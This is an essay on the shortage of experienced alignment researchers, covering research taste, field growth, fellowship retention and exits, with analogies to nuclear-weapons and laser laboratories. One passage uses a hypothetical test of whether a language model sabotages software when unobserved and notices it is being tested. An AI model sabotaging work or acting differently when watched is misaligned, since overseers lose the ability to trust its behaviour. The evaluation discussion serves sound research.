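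This knowledge was easier to lose than it appeared. The basic physics was public, and the laboratories simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, which contained decades of written results. But the designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even the best programs left out major pieces of physics, and that a person had to judge which predictions to trust. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but could not, because it kept changing.

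The US nuclear weapons laboratories once went through something similar to a research team losing its experienced members. In 1958 the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years, and some senior staff left towards the end of that time. People who had been there recalled that the remaining staff, especially the young ones, came to trust their calculations more. After testing resumed, a test of the effects of ageing on weapons showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated them, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile. The timing suggests that losing senior staff contributed to the false confidence, but the laboratories had also gone without tests, so it is hard to say how much.

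MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if nuclear weapons design stopped for about two generations, the next designers would have to reinvent much of it. In a newspaper summary of their work, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they gave the first Soviet bomb as evidence. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet copying it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. But much of the work went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay was not due to missing know-how alone.

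They also cautioned that the designers were arguing against a test ban at the time and had good reason to stress how much depended on their own judgement. Modern warheads also work close to the limits of what is possible and need more expert judgement than a crude bomb would. Later designers could borrow skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives, and just knowing that the task was possible would help them.

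Since then the laboratories have lost most of that generation without losing the ability to maintain the weapons. Linton Brooks, then head of the government agency in charge of them, said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that the remaining staff who had seen a weapon through from concept to service would fit in one bus. But according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, the laboratories used supercomputers and small underground experiments to train a new generation. Their senior managers still said that the reliability of the stockpile depended on expert judgement. An employer with enough money and warning can apparently train successors, though without full tests it cannot easily tell whether they are as good.

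Alignment research is less vulnerable to a single departure than weapons design because many groups work on it at once, so one person leaving rarely removes the last person with a given skill. That loss is a danger only for a small team or for a research agenda that one or two people understand. But weapons designers usually knew whether a test explosion had worked, while an alignment experiment can give a wrong answer that looks exactly like a right one.

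### Judging whether a result is real

Suppose a team tests whether a language model will sabotage a piece of software when nobody seems to be watching, and the software ends up broken in 12 of 100 runs. A newcomer might report a sabotage rate of 12%. A colleague who has run many such tests would read the 12 transcripts first, and might find that in nine of them a tool had crashed and the model had broken the software by accident. For the other three, she would ask whether the instructions could have sounded like permission and whether the model had worked out that it was being tested. A checklist can include all of these questions, but not a fault that nobody has met before, which she may notice only because something in a transcript looks odd to her.

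Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the activity inside it, has the same problem. *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), by Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, includes an exercise for beginners. They collect 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, record a small model's average internal activity on each set, and subtract the sad average from the happy one. If they add the difference to the model's activity as it writes, its text should become happier, and another model can score the change.

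A careful beginner can do all this from the instructions, but saying what she has found is harder. The difference might represent happiness, or it might represent exclamation marks, informal language or approval of any kind. Nanda writes in *My Research Process* that a good experiment feels clean to him, while after a bad one he can still think of many alternative explanations. An experienced researcher can usually think of more of these explanations and has a better idea of which ones are worth a day's work to rule out.

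A team that loses this kind of judgement may not notice. In *My Research Process*, another post in the same series, Nanda warns that a researcher with too little scepticism does not feel credulous; "it just feels like doing research." If the most sceptical member of a team leaves, the work may seem to speed up for a while because fewer results are held back for checking. The weapons laboratories had a similar experience between 1958 and the end of the pause.

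### How research leads say they learned taste

Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers, according to *How I Think About My Research Process*. He uses "research taste" broadly, to mean the judgement a researcher needs when a decision in a project has no obvious right answer, such as which problem to choose, which odd results to pursue, or which experiments will settle a question. In his view, it combines gut feeling, explicit knowledge of the subject, a sense of which problems in the field matter, and enough conviction to keep going when experiments fail.

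He thinks that talent helps but that taste is mostly learned, and learned slowly because feedback takes so long. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months or years to find out whether the whole project was a good idea. If each project takes six months, in two years she gets only four lessons in choosing projects and perhaps several hundred in designing experiments. This is one reason a researcher in her third year can be an excellent experimenter and still not be ready to lead a team.

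Nanda compares learning from a mentor to training a machine learning model on labelled examples rather than by trial and error. He advises juniors to guess what their mentor will say before asking, and to find out why whenever they guess wrong. He also advises them to repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they have missed. All of this requires a mentor, so when a third-year researcher leaves, the juniors she was helping lose some of the feedback they need to reach her level.

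Nanda also observes that people tend to become confident in their ideas well before they become good at choosing them. He often mentors researchers who are too attached to a flawed idea, and says it helps them to see a few of their exciting ideas fail. A more senior colleague can suggest a quick test in the first week, so that a flawed idea fails early. Without that advice, a junior researcher may take three months to learn the same lesson.

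This is one research lead's account, mostly of one kind of research. Nobody has measured how quickly alignment researchers acquire taste with or without a mentor. Nanda also became a lead unusually young, so his progress is a poor guide to how long most people take. But his account agrees closely with what the Glasgow physicists said about Chekhov, who also taught them when to stop believing a result.

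### What survives a move within the field

Researchers mostly take their research taste with them when they leave, although Nanda warns that taste often transfers poorly from other fields and can bring bad habits with it. That is a reason for caution about replacing a mid-career alignment researcher with someone experienced in another field, however able. Moves within alignment should be easier. A researcher who moves between interpretability teams can use nearly everything she knows. If she moves to a team that tests models for dangerous behaviour, she keeps her scepticism and her skill in designing experiments but loses some of her sense of which internal measurements to trust.

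An experienced researcher's memory of failed attempts is valuable because so few of them are published. Nanda calls published papers a biased sample, since researchers mostly publish what worked. If she moves to a new employer in the same area, she can avoid approaches that she knows have failed. If her old employer was a company, she may not be free to explain why she avoids them, so her new colleagues benefit from her choices without learning the reasons. Her old team may repeat the failed experiments after she leaves.

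Of the things a departing researcher takes away, knowledge of a particular codebase or model is the least useful elsewhere. The large AI companies that MATS interviewed mainly used their own engineers to fill jobs putting safety methods into products. These engineers already knew the company's systems and standards, which an equally skilled outsider would have to learn first. Losing this knowledge matters little to a team that works with public models and open tools, but a lot to one that depends on private code only two people understand.

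A senior researcher who changes employers starts supervising again after a few months, so the field recovers most of the lost supervision. But the juniors she leaves behind have to start again with a supervisor who does not know their strengths or the mistakes they tend to make.

An experienced researcher who moves to another alignment employer also keeps the trust she has earned in the field. Employers told MATS that a professor's reference is no substitute for one from an alignment researcher they know, because every professor describes every student as brilliant. Her references still count at the new employer, and she can recommend former colleagues to people who had never heard of them. If she leaves the field, her word will probably count for less each year as she loses touch with current work. Trust affects research as well as hiring. The Glasgow team kept working through months of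 failure because they trusted Chekhov, and alignment researchers may spend months following up a surprising result only if they trust the person who found it.

A researcher's move within the field can even benefit it. A third of the transfers of know-how that Collins mapped among laser laboratories happened because a person moved. When a researcher takes know-how from a team that has plenty of it to one that has none, the field may gain more than her old team loses.

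### How much a newcomer can learn from written sources

More of alignment research is written down than was true of laser building in 1970. Nanda says interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, because there are many tutorials, experiments need little computing power and results come quickly. He advises beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each. Language models can explain papers and fill gaps in background knowledge. With these resources, a capable newcomer can take over routine experiments within months.

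Written advice helps less with judgement. Polanyi, quoted in Front Porch Republic, thought that the rules of an art could guide only people who already had some practical knowledge of it. Nanda advises beginners to set research taste aside at first, borrow problems from papers or mentors, and make finding a good mentor a major priority. He has written several long posts on how to acquire taste, but still calls a mentor perhaps the biggest accelerator.

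Teams could write down more than they do. Collins proposed that scientists report how hard a result was to get, including how many months it took, how many attempts failed, and how many attempts it usually takes now. A team that knew a measurement had needed 165 attempts (the figure is from his hypothetical example) would know not to give up after 20. An alignment team could record the same things about an evaluation in a paragraph, so that when a researcher leaves, her successors have her method and some idea of how long to persist with it.

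Some of what leaves with an experienced researcher would soon have lost its value anyway. Nanda warned in September 2025 that his advice on using language models would go out of date fast, and the models he recommended are now more than a year old. Research approaches change too. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how his team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards work it could check against practical tasks. A researcher who had spent three years on the older methods would have found some of her expertise less useful whether she stayed or left, though her habit of looking for other explanations would have remained just as useful.

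Experienced people can also pass on mistakes. One of the laser laboratories in Collins's study gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossibly difficult. Another filed its electrodes roughly by hand from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly. Collins estimated that the struggling group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its peers. A newcomer who has never been told about such a requirement may be the first to discover that it is unnecessary.

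These points make the loss of technique and of knowledge about particular models less serious, because newcomers can learn both and both go out of date quickly. They apply much less to the loss of supervision, or of the judgement needed to distrust a convincing result.

### A team of five loses its only third-year researcher

A hypothetical team has a research lead, one researcher in her third year and three juniors. Each junior needs four hours of supervision a week and the third-year researcher needs two, 14 hours in total. The lead can give nine hours and the third-year researcher gives the other five, so everyone gets enough.

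The third-year researcher leaves, and the team hires a newcomer who needs six hours of supervision a week for the first few months. The four juniors now need 18 hours a week between them, and only the lead can supervise them.

| | Before | With a newcomer | With a third-year researcher from another team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Supervision needed (hours a week) | 14 | 18 | 14 |
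| Supervision available (hours a week) | 14 | 9 | 14, once she has settled in |

With the newcomer, the team has half the supervision it needs. The lead could double her supervising time to 18 hours a week, but she would lose more than a working day of her own research. One of the juniors might supervise the newcomer for three hours and learn a good deal, but the team would still be six hours short. If the newcomer develops as fast as the woman she replaced, she will begin to fill that role in a little over two years. Hiring a third-year researcher from another team would solve the problem much sooner but leave that team with the same vacancy.

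The team also loses what the departing researcher remembered. Say she had abandoned 30 experiments and written up ten of them. If her colleagues unknowingly repeat four of the other 20, at a week each, they lose about a month of one person's time. She also knew that an old scoring script sometimes counted crashes as sabotage. If two juniors spend a month on a result caused by this fault, the team loses another two months of work. She might have prevented most of that by spending a couple of days writing careful notes, but notes cannot replace the missing nine hours a week.

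The field loses her five hours of supervision a week until she has settled in at another alignment team or, if she left the field, until someone else has learned enough to provide that supervision.

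## The case that growth and a lack of posts cause the shortage

If a field doubles in size every three years and nobody leaves, half its members have less than three years' experience. Its employers will meet many beginners and few veterans, which is what alignment employers report. On this view, the shortage of research leads is mainly a side effect of fast growth, and much of it would go away with time. The field also trains far more beginners than it has lasting jobs for, so many who leave never had a lasting job in it.

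### How large the field is and how fast it has grown

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed count. Its author used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time-equivalent staff each had working on AI safety. The estimates add up to 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 people at 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy. Three years earlier, the same author had estimated about 300 and 100 people, respectively. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 gives annual growth of 24% in the number of organisations and 21% in staff.

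The totals could be too high or too low. An academic who works on technical safety objected that the author had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so had missed researchers elsewhere who do the same work. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the author credited with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice.

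Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* gave a range from 1,100 to a few thousand. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. When Zurek reviewed the evidence in spring 2026 for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the latest estimate she considered high-quality dated from 2023.

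The share of experienced people depends more on the growth rate than on the total, and 21% is probably too low. The author counted each organisation at its present size from its founding year onwards, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. The listed organisations that existed in 2020 add up to 154 people even at their present size, which implies growth of about 32% a year since then. The list may omit some organisations that have closed, and including them would lower that figure. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* gives 28% a year as the growth rate in the author's older model. The arithmetic below uses a fairly cautious 24% and also shows other rates.

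### How few veterans a growing field would have anyway

A field of 1,000 people that has grown 24% a year had 341 members five years ago. Even if all 341 stayed, only 34% of the field can have five years' experience. If 10% of people leave the field each year and employers replace them all with newcomers, 201 of the 341 remain, or about 20% of the field.

In general, if headcount grows by a fraction g each year and a fraction x of people leave each year, then:

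share with at least five years' experience = ((1 − x) / (1 + g))^5

| Yearly growth | Nobody leaves | 10% leave each year | 20% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 59% | 33% |
| 21% | 39% | 23% | 13% |
| 24% | 34% | 20% | 11% |
| 32% | 25% | 15% | 8% |

The formula treats everyone as equally likely to leave and every new hire as a beginner. As in the pipeline model, the 10% is illustrative rather than measured, and moving to another employer in the field does not count as leaving.

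With these numbers, growth divides the share of veterans by 2.9, and exits divide it by a further 1.7. So growth accounts for most of the scarcity, though exits contribute substantially. If 20% of people left each year, exits would reduce the share slightly more than growth does.

More than three-quarters of the individual technical organisations on the 2025 list were also too new that year to have given a beginner five years of training, because they had started in 2021 or later.

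But growth makes veterans scarce only relative to the newcomers who need their help, while exits reduce the number of veterans. In the example, the field would have the same 341 veterans even if it had taken on none of its 659 newcomers. A funder who wants as many research leads as possible therefore gains nothing by slowing recruitment, and would have fewer leads in five years. There are about two newcomers for each veteran if nobody leaves, and about four if 10% of people leave each year. Growth may explain most of the low share, but if 40% of veterans become leads, as in the pipeline model, exits still nearly double the number of people each lead has to look after, from about six to about eleven.

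Five years is also a convention, and beginners may become useful much sooner. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs training programmes and supports university groups, used to estimate that the most promising people in its programmes took one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, mainly because people are quicker to abandon other plans and start direct work. The estimate covers only these most promising people, and having an impact is much easier than leading a team.

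### More people in training than posts to hold them

Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, more than the 2025 analysis counted in the entire field. The programmes are still growing. Kairos runs SPAR, which pairs beginners with research mentors. SPAR's latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. MATS (2026) moved to three fellowships a year. OpenAI (2026) announced its own safety fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

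The number of jobs is harder to find, but the same growth figures allow a rough estimate. A field of 1,100 people that grows by 24% a year and replaces another 10% has about 375 openings a year, or one for every five to seven people who finish a fellowship. The ratio in American engineering is not much worse, at 7.8 new doctorates for each professorship that falls vacant. The field's true ratio may be much better. If it has 3,000 people, there are about 1,000 openings a year. Some fellows are also students who don't need a job yet, and others complete two programmes and are counted twice. But fellows also compete with people who never did a fellowship.

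Kairos searched the records of all its programmes and found around 80 people who had since taken full-time roles in core AI safety organisations. It calls this a conservative count, and many participants are still at university. Even so, 80 is small compared with the 500 or more people SPAR alone now takes in a single round.

Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowship programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job. Of these people, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one afterwards. Only 6.9% of MATS fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 20.2% of fellows from ERA, which seems to prepare people for other programmes.

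Clay thought this did not look very efficient. A commenter who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before was less worried, and compared repeat fellows to students who do several internships before graduating. One in nine is too few to show that most alumni are stuck. The real rate may be higher, though, because Clay's sample includes only people who list the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total, and people are less likely to list less prestigious programmes.

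MATS followed one cohort of 18 people for five months after their funded extensions ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS said the unemployment was partly because there were fewer safety jobs than interested researchers. With so few people, one more job offer would have changed these results noticeably.

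Moving from one fellowship to the next resembles the life of a postdoc, a researcher who has finished a doctorate and works on fixed-term contracts while hoping for a permanent post. Postdocs and fellows both depend on temporary funding and must repeatedly compete for positions. Fellows have less security, since many fellowships last about three months, while a postdoc contract usually lasts a year or more. Some fellowships pay reasonably well. MATS, for example, offers $5,000 a month plus housing and meals. Nobody has published a census of who in AI safety holds a lasting job and who lives on grants and fellowships, so it is impossible to say how common this way of working is.

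The comparison with postdocs fails at the senior level, where alignment organisations have posts they cannot fill. The shortage of posts is therefore mostly a shortage of junior posts. One reason employers don't create more of them, according to those MATS interviewed in late 2025, is that nobody has time to supervise more juniors. Where that is the obstacle, the lack of posts results from the lack of leads, which supports the compounding argument. But at some of the larger employers the obstacle is an internal limit on headcount, and retaining more mid-career researchers would not create more junior posts there.

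*There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that existing organisations were not growing fast enough to use the available talent, so the field needed new ones. Its author admitted to some bias, having just helped found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. New organisations are not bound by the headcount limits of existing ones. But a research organisation needs a founder who can lead research, so starting more of them also takes up experienced people, at least at first.

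### When a failed job search looks like a departure

Suppose a researcher in her third year works at a small nonprofit on a grant that ends in June. She applies for eight jobs and reaches the last round for two of them. In October, with her savings running down, she accepts an offer from a software company. Anyone who checks where she works now will count her as having left the field. If she answers a survey about why she left, she may say that the new job pays better, which is true and easier to say than that nobody in alignment hired her.

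Many people who leave probably choose to, but only once they have very few options left. One Canadian software developer took a master's degree that many people in policy had taken, wrote a thesis on preparing for AI crises and spent a summer in a government placement. The developer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organisations connected with a major international report on AI safety, but did not get a single interview. A year after the placement ended, the developer no longer had the energy to continue and gave up.

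Other people leave before they have to. A researcher with eight months left on her contract and a mortgage application to make might accept a permanent job elsewhere while a renewal is still possible. She gave up her post, but she might have stayed if it had been permanent.

In the pipeline model, each of these people lowers annual retention by the same amount. The compounding argument holds whatever their reasons for leaving, because the field loses a possible lead each time, but the remedy depends on those reasons. A better manager or a pay rise might keep someone who is unhappy in her job, but wouldn't help someone whose job has ended. If the number of posts is fixed, persuading one person to stay may only force someone else out.

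### Hiring people who already have the experience

Gleave noted that fast-growing start-ups mostly hire people who already have the skills, and he wanted ways to draw established researchers into AI safety in large numbers. He also warned that it can be surprisingly hard to change what researchers work on.

Hiring experienced people from other fields could ease the shortage, but how much depends heavily on how long they take to learn what they are missing. In the example with 24% growth and 10% exits, 20% of people have five years in the field. If one hire in six could do a veteran's work on arrival, the share of people able to do it would rise to about 34%, the same as if nobody ever left. If experienced entrants first needed two years to learn the field, they would have to make up more than two in five hires to have the same effect.

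*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* is optimistic about recruiting experienced people. It argues that fellowships suit beginners but not people with established careers, who would have to quit their jobs, take a large pay cut and spend three months in a programme with no guarantee of work afterwards. Instead, organisers would invite people with outstanding records to a short workshop, with no application required. Those who wanted to change career would get a grant to cover the transition, then help finding a co-founder or a senior job. The first step is modelled on an event called Praxis, whose organisers picked champion debaters from competition results, gave them some reading and two days of talks, and then helped those who were interested apply for positions. Kairos also plans workshops for experienced entrants.

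A commenter doubted that a few days could do so much, arguing that people can pick up a shallow version of an unfamiliar outlook by themselves, but most need structured help before they can really think in a new way. The commenter also thought some of the obstacles were useful because they test commitment, though family duties can stop committed people too. For an operations job, however, knowing the basics and learning the rest over time might be enough.

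A round of 25 interviews covered 18 professionals trying to enter the field, with about 15 years' experience on average, and seven of the field's leaders and recruiters. Thirteen of the 18 described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Others found that interviewers could not interpret experience from outside the field, and that questions about values tested familiarity with the community's events and vocabulary. Seven of the 18 had reached a point where they no longer felt able to keep trying.

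Employers had complaints too. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Another found that people with strong operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. Most of the entrants came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, so they may have been unusually frustrated. They also came largely from policy, law, operations, communications and similar work. Their experience suggests that the field turns away some capable managers and specialists, but it is weak evidence about whether outsiders could lead alignment research.

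One experienced hiring manager preferred to promote from within. The manager wrote that a researcher who had come through a fellowship could learn to manage people adequately, but that someone with a business degree and no technical training could not learn enough to decide which research to prioritise. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, and recalled teaching maths to non-technical staff at a charity, who all dropped out. These objections do not apply to experienced machine learning researchers, who already have the technical knowledge. They may still have to unlearn habits from their old field, as Nanda warned, but that should take less time than training a graduate from scratch. They are the most plausible outside source of research leads, but nobody has published figures on how many have made the move or how long it took them.

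Experienced entrants can also leave. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety?*, whose author spent the summer of 2026 in a residency among AI safety organisations, points out that programmes count the people they place but rarely check on them later, so someone who leaves within six months still counts as a success. Experienced people have more to lose by moving and know what good management looks like, so weak management may drive them away sooner. They also need jobs that use their ten years of experience, which enthusiasm for the cause does not guarantee. Organisations that recruit them therefore still need to work on retention.

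### Whether generalists are scarcer than researchers

Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest gap was now in generalists, who manage programmes, run organisations, recruit staff or start new projects, rather than researchers. The argument drew on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They and other organisations said that a research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies drew hundreds of applications but only zero to five suitable people. Kairos counted about seven fellowships for generalist work, with roughly 300 places a year, compared with more than 20 fellowships for research.

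The field may lack research posts because it lacks people who can help organisations grow. Zurek suggested that a good head of operations could allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Such a person might also free a research lead from fundraising and office problems. In that case, the lack of posts would have nothing to do with how many mid-career researchers leave. In the 80,000 Hours survey, leaders named chiefs of staff but not senior researchers as hard to hire, which fits this view.

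Kairos has a stake in this, since it helped launch a residency for generalists at the same time. It did not claim that the field had enough strong researchers or that generalists mattered more. "Qualified applicants" for a research vacancy may suit a junior post but be unable to lead a team. The field could easily have too many applicants for its research jobs, too few research leads and too few generalists at once.

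The balance may already be changing. Kairos reports that many people have moved from research into generalist work since April, and MATS has added a track for founders and people who build up the field. Some of those people might otherwise have become research leads. If a mid-career researcher leaves research to run a fellowship, she still works in AI safety and may help train dozens of others, but alignment research loses a possible lead.

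### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Exit rates would be the most useful evidence. If a study of everyone who took a first alignment research job in, say, 2021 found that 3% a year had left the field, growth would explain nearly all of the scarcity. At 20% a year, exits would explain slightly more than growth. The study would also have to record whether those who left had an offer to stay in alignment at the time, and how long they had been looking. If many had no offer, that would suggest a lack of posts.

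Employers could record what happens after each mid-career departure, and their hiring records should already contain most of this information. If they usually have several people of similar ability waiting, as a university does when a professor retires, the departure does the field little harm and the field is short of posts. If they hire a beginner or leave the job empty for a year, the field is short of people at that stage.

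New money would be another test. Kairos has raised $50 million for two years, and Zurek expected a stock market flotation of Anthropic to bring in much more than the field was ready to manage. If organisations with new funds quickly create junior research jobs and the people in them get proper supervision, a lack of posts was holding the field back. If they mostly compete to hire the same few leads and junior hiring barely increases, mentoring capacity was the limit.

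A slowdown in growth would also help distinguish the two explanations. If growth fell from 24% to 10% a year and nobody left, the share of people with five years' experience would rise from 34% to 62% within five years. With 10% leaving each year, it would rise from 20% to only 37%, and with 20% leaving, from 11% to 20%. If the field stopped growing quickly and still had few experienced people five years later, its youth could no longer explain the shortage.

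## The case that most people who leave a job stay in the field

Researchers who leave an employer don't necessarily leave alignment research. Many join another group in the field or start their own, and some do more good there than they did before. If most departures are like that, high turnover need not reduce the supply of future leads, and the compounding argument applies only to the minority who leave the field.

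### Four places to go next

A researcher who leaves an alignment job can go to another alignment employer, start a new alignment organisation, move to adjacent work such as AI policy or grantmaking, or leave the field. In adjacent work she is still part of AI safety, but she no longer does alignment research or trains people in it. Researchers who leave the field may go into ordinary software, unrelated academic work or capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful.

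Suppose that 20 of every 100 alignment researchers leave their jobs in a year:

| Where they go | Number | Still in AI safety? | Could still become an alignment research lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another alignment employer | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| A new alignment organisation | 2 | Yes | Yes, perhaps sooner |
| Adjacent work | 4 | Yes | Only if they return |
| Exit from the field | 4 | No | Only if they return |

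The employers in this example lose 20% of their researchers a year, alignment research loses 8%, and AI safety as a whole loses 4%. If those rates held and nobody returned, after five years 33 of the original 100 would still be in their first job, 66 would still do alignment research, and 82 would still work in AI safety.

The pipeline model requires the retention rate for alignment research, which is 92% here. Someone who used staff turnover instead would enter 80% and conclude that the number of leads was growing by 1.9% a year, when it was growing by about 8%. Most published figures come closest to the retention rate for AI safety as a whole, and using that rate would overstate growth.

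### What became of fellowship alumni

Nobody has published yearly exit rates for alignment researchers. The closest substitute is data on people who completed fellowships, most of which comes from MATS. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and 2025, checked on one group of fellows five months after their funded extension, and gives an overall figure when it recruits. Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers eight other programmes as well.

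| Source | People covered | Share still in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni of its first four programmes | 78% |
| MATS extension group, December 2024 | 18 of 36 fellows | 61% full-time, another 22% partly |
| MATS survey, third quarter of 2025 | 106 alumni whose cohort is known | 83% to 100%, depending on cohort |
| MATS recruitment notice, autumn 2025 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% |
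| *Where do AI safety fellows go?* | 647 people from nine fellowships | About 80% |

The 2024 survey had the clearest categories. Of the 72 respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or AI control, which is the study of how to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78% still in the field. But only 46% of the alumni responded, so the share of all alumni still in the field could have been anywhere from 36%, if every nonrespondent had left, to 90%, if every one had stayed. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have changed careers have less reason to fill in the form, so the true share was probably somewhat below 78%.

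In the discussion of that survey, MATS said it was also looking up where each former fellow worked, since this is usually public. The 80% in its later notices may come from those searches, in which case it would depend less on who answers surveys. MATS gave about the same figure when it recruited for summer 2026. MATS doesn't explain its method in either notice, and it has an interest in reporting a high number because it wants applicants.

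The 2025 survey is the least useful for judging retention. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond, and it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Well over half of the 106 respondents came from the two latest programmes, including 33 from one that had started that summer, so they had hardly had time to leave. The written summary also gives a lower range than the table does for alumni working at AI safety organisations, from 50% to more than 80%.

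Clay's sample has the same weakness, because it includes people who were still on a fellowship when he looked them up. A third of the 647 came from MATS, so the two 80% figures partly cover the same people. When a commenter asked how he had decided who worked in AI safety, Clay replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

The result can change a lot depending on who counts as being in the field. In the extension group, 11 of the 18 people worked full-time on AI safety and four more did some related work, so MATS could have reported either 61% or 83%. The remaining three had no job. Classifying individuals also takes judgment. One respondent to the 2024 survey was a postdoc on an unrelated subject who still thought about alignment in spare moments. Another had spent years applying for AI safety jobs and found living on short grants too stressful.

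Counting the people who work in AI safety at two different times doesn't show how many stayed either. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 graduates of that year's course later worked more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. That is a large net gain, but all of the original 18 could have stayed, or half of them could have left.

### What 80% would mean over five years

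If a fraction 0.8 of alumni are still in the field after T years on average, and people leave at a steady rate, then annual retention is 0.8^(1/T). With T at 2.5 years, that is about 91% a year, and 64% would remain after five years. The result depends heavily on T:

| Average time since the fellowship | Annual retention | Still in the field after five years | Growth in leads in the pipeline model |
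|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 86% | 48% | 4.9% |
| 2 years | 89% | 57% | 6.6% |
| 2.5 years | 91% | 64% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 years | 94% | 73% | 8.9% |

The alumni covered by the autumn 2025 MATS figure had finished the programme about one to three and a half years earlier. Later programmes were larger, so the average was probably closer to two years than two and a half. The last column is also too optimistic, because some alumni still in AI safety do policy or security work and are not on track to lead alignment research.

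But people may not leave at a steady rate. Some fellows never find a job in the field, as the three unemployed people out of 18 suggest. Suppose 15% of fellows never get started and the rest leave steadily. Then 94% of those who did start would still be there after two and a half years, a retention rate of about 98% a year. At that rate, exits would explain almost none of the scarcity of research leads. The 80% figure is therefore compatible with the field losing one in seven of its people every year or only one in fifty of those who find work.

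None of these figures measures retention among mid-career researchers. Many of the alumni had not yet held a paid alignment job, and even the earliest MATS fellows had finished the program only three and a half years before MATS published the 80% figure. Retention could fall in later years, as researchers get better outside offers and more of them have children or mortgages. It could also improve, because the people least suited to the work will have already left. The alumni data make it likely that most people who finish a good fellowship stay in AI safety for the first few years, but they are weak evidence about what happens later.

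### How many people think about leaving

A 2026 survey probably included more mid-career people, though it asked what they thought and not what they went on to do. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on AI safety, other threats to human survival, animal welfare and similar causes. In an 80,000 Hours interview, he said that between 60 and 110 people had answered each question, and his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, put the total at about 80. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

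Of these people, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological strain. About 59% had experienced burnout, 68% had trouble switching off after work, and 52% said the strain reduced their effectiveness at least moderately. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

Burnout at this level may not be unusual. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported a survey of workers in general in which 53% had felt burned out because of their job in the past year. Only 26% had considered quitting over their mental health, and at least 6% had quit. If the people in Greenberg's survey followed through at the same rate, about 10% would leave their jobs. This is a very rough guess, because Greenberg's question included cutting back, his sample was small, and people who were struggling may have been more eager to answer. The survey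 of workers also left out anyone who had quit and not yet found another job.

Some of the people who quit would also stay in the field. An alignment researcher worn out by release deadlines at an AI company might be happy in a university group. But a researcher who stays in her job and is too exhausted to think well or help her juniors still counts as retained in every figure above.

### Where some well-known people went

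The founding of Anthropic is the most prominent example of people leaving one employer to create another. Dario Amodei had spent more than four years at OpenAI and was its vice-president of research when he left at the end of 2020. He and several colleagues who also left started Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put AI safety first, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure*. OpenAI lost a group of senior people at once, but alignment researchers gained another large employer, which has since hired many former fellows. Anthropic also builds some of the world's most powerful AI models, so anyone who thinks another competitor makes AI development more dangerous could reasonably count its founding as a loss.

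Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, aged 27, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had come to think that neither company was acting responsibly. He said he was leaving the industry altogether, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity vested. His announcement drew more than 115 million views.

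Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, so his resignation did not change the number of alignment researchers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but did not resign. A tally of departures from the news would have included Coxon without showing that Hubinger had stayed.

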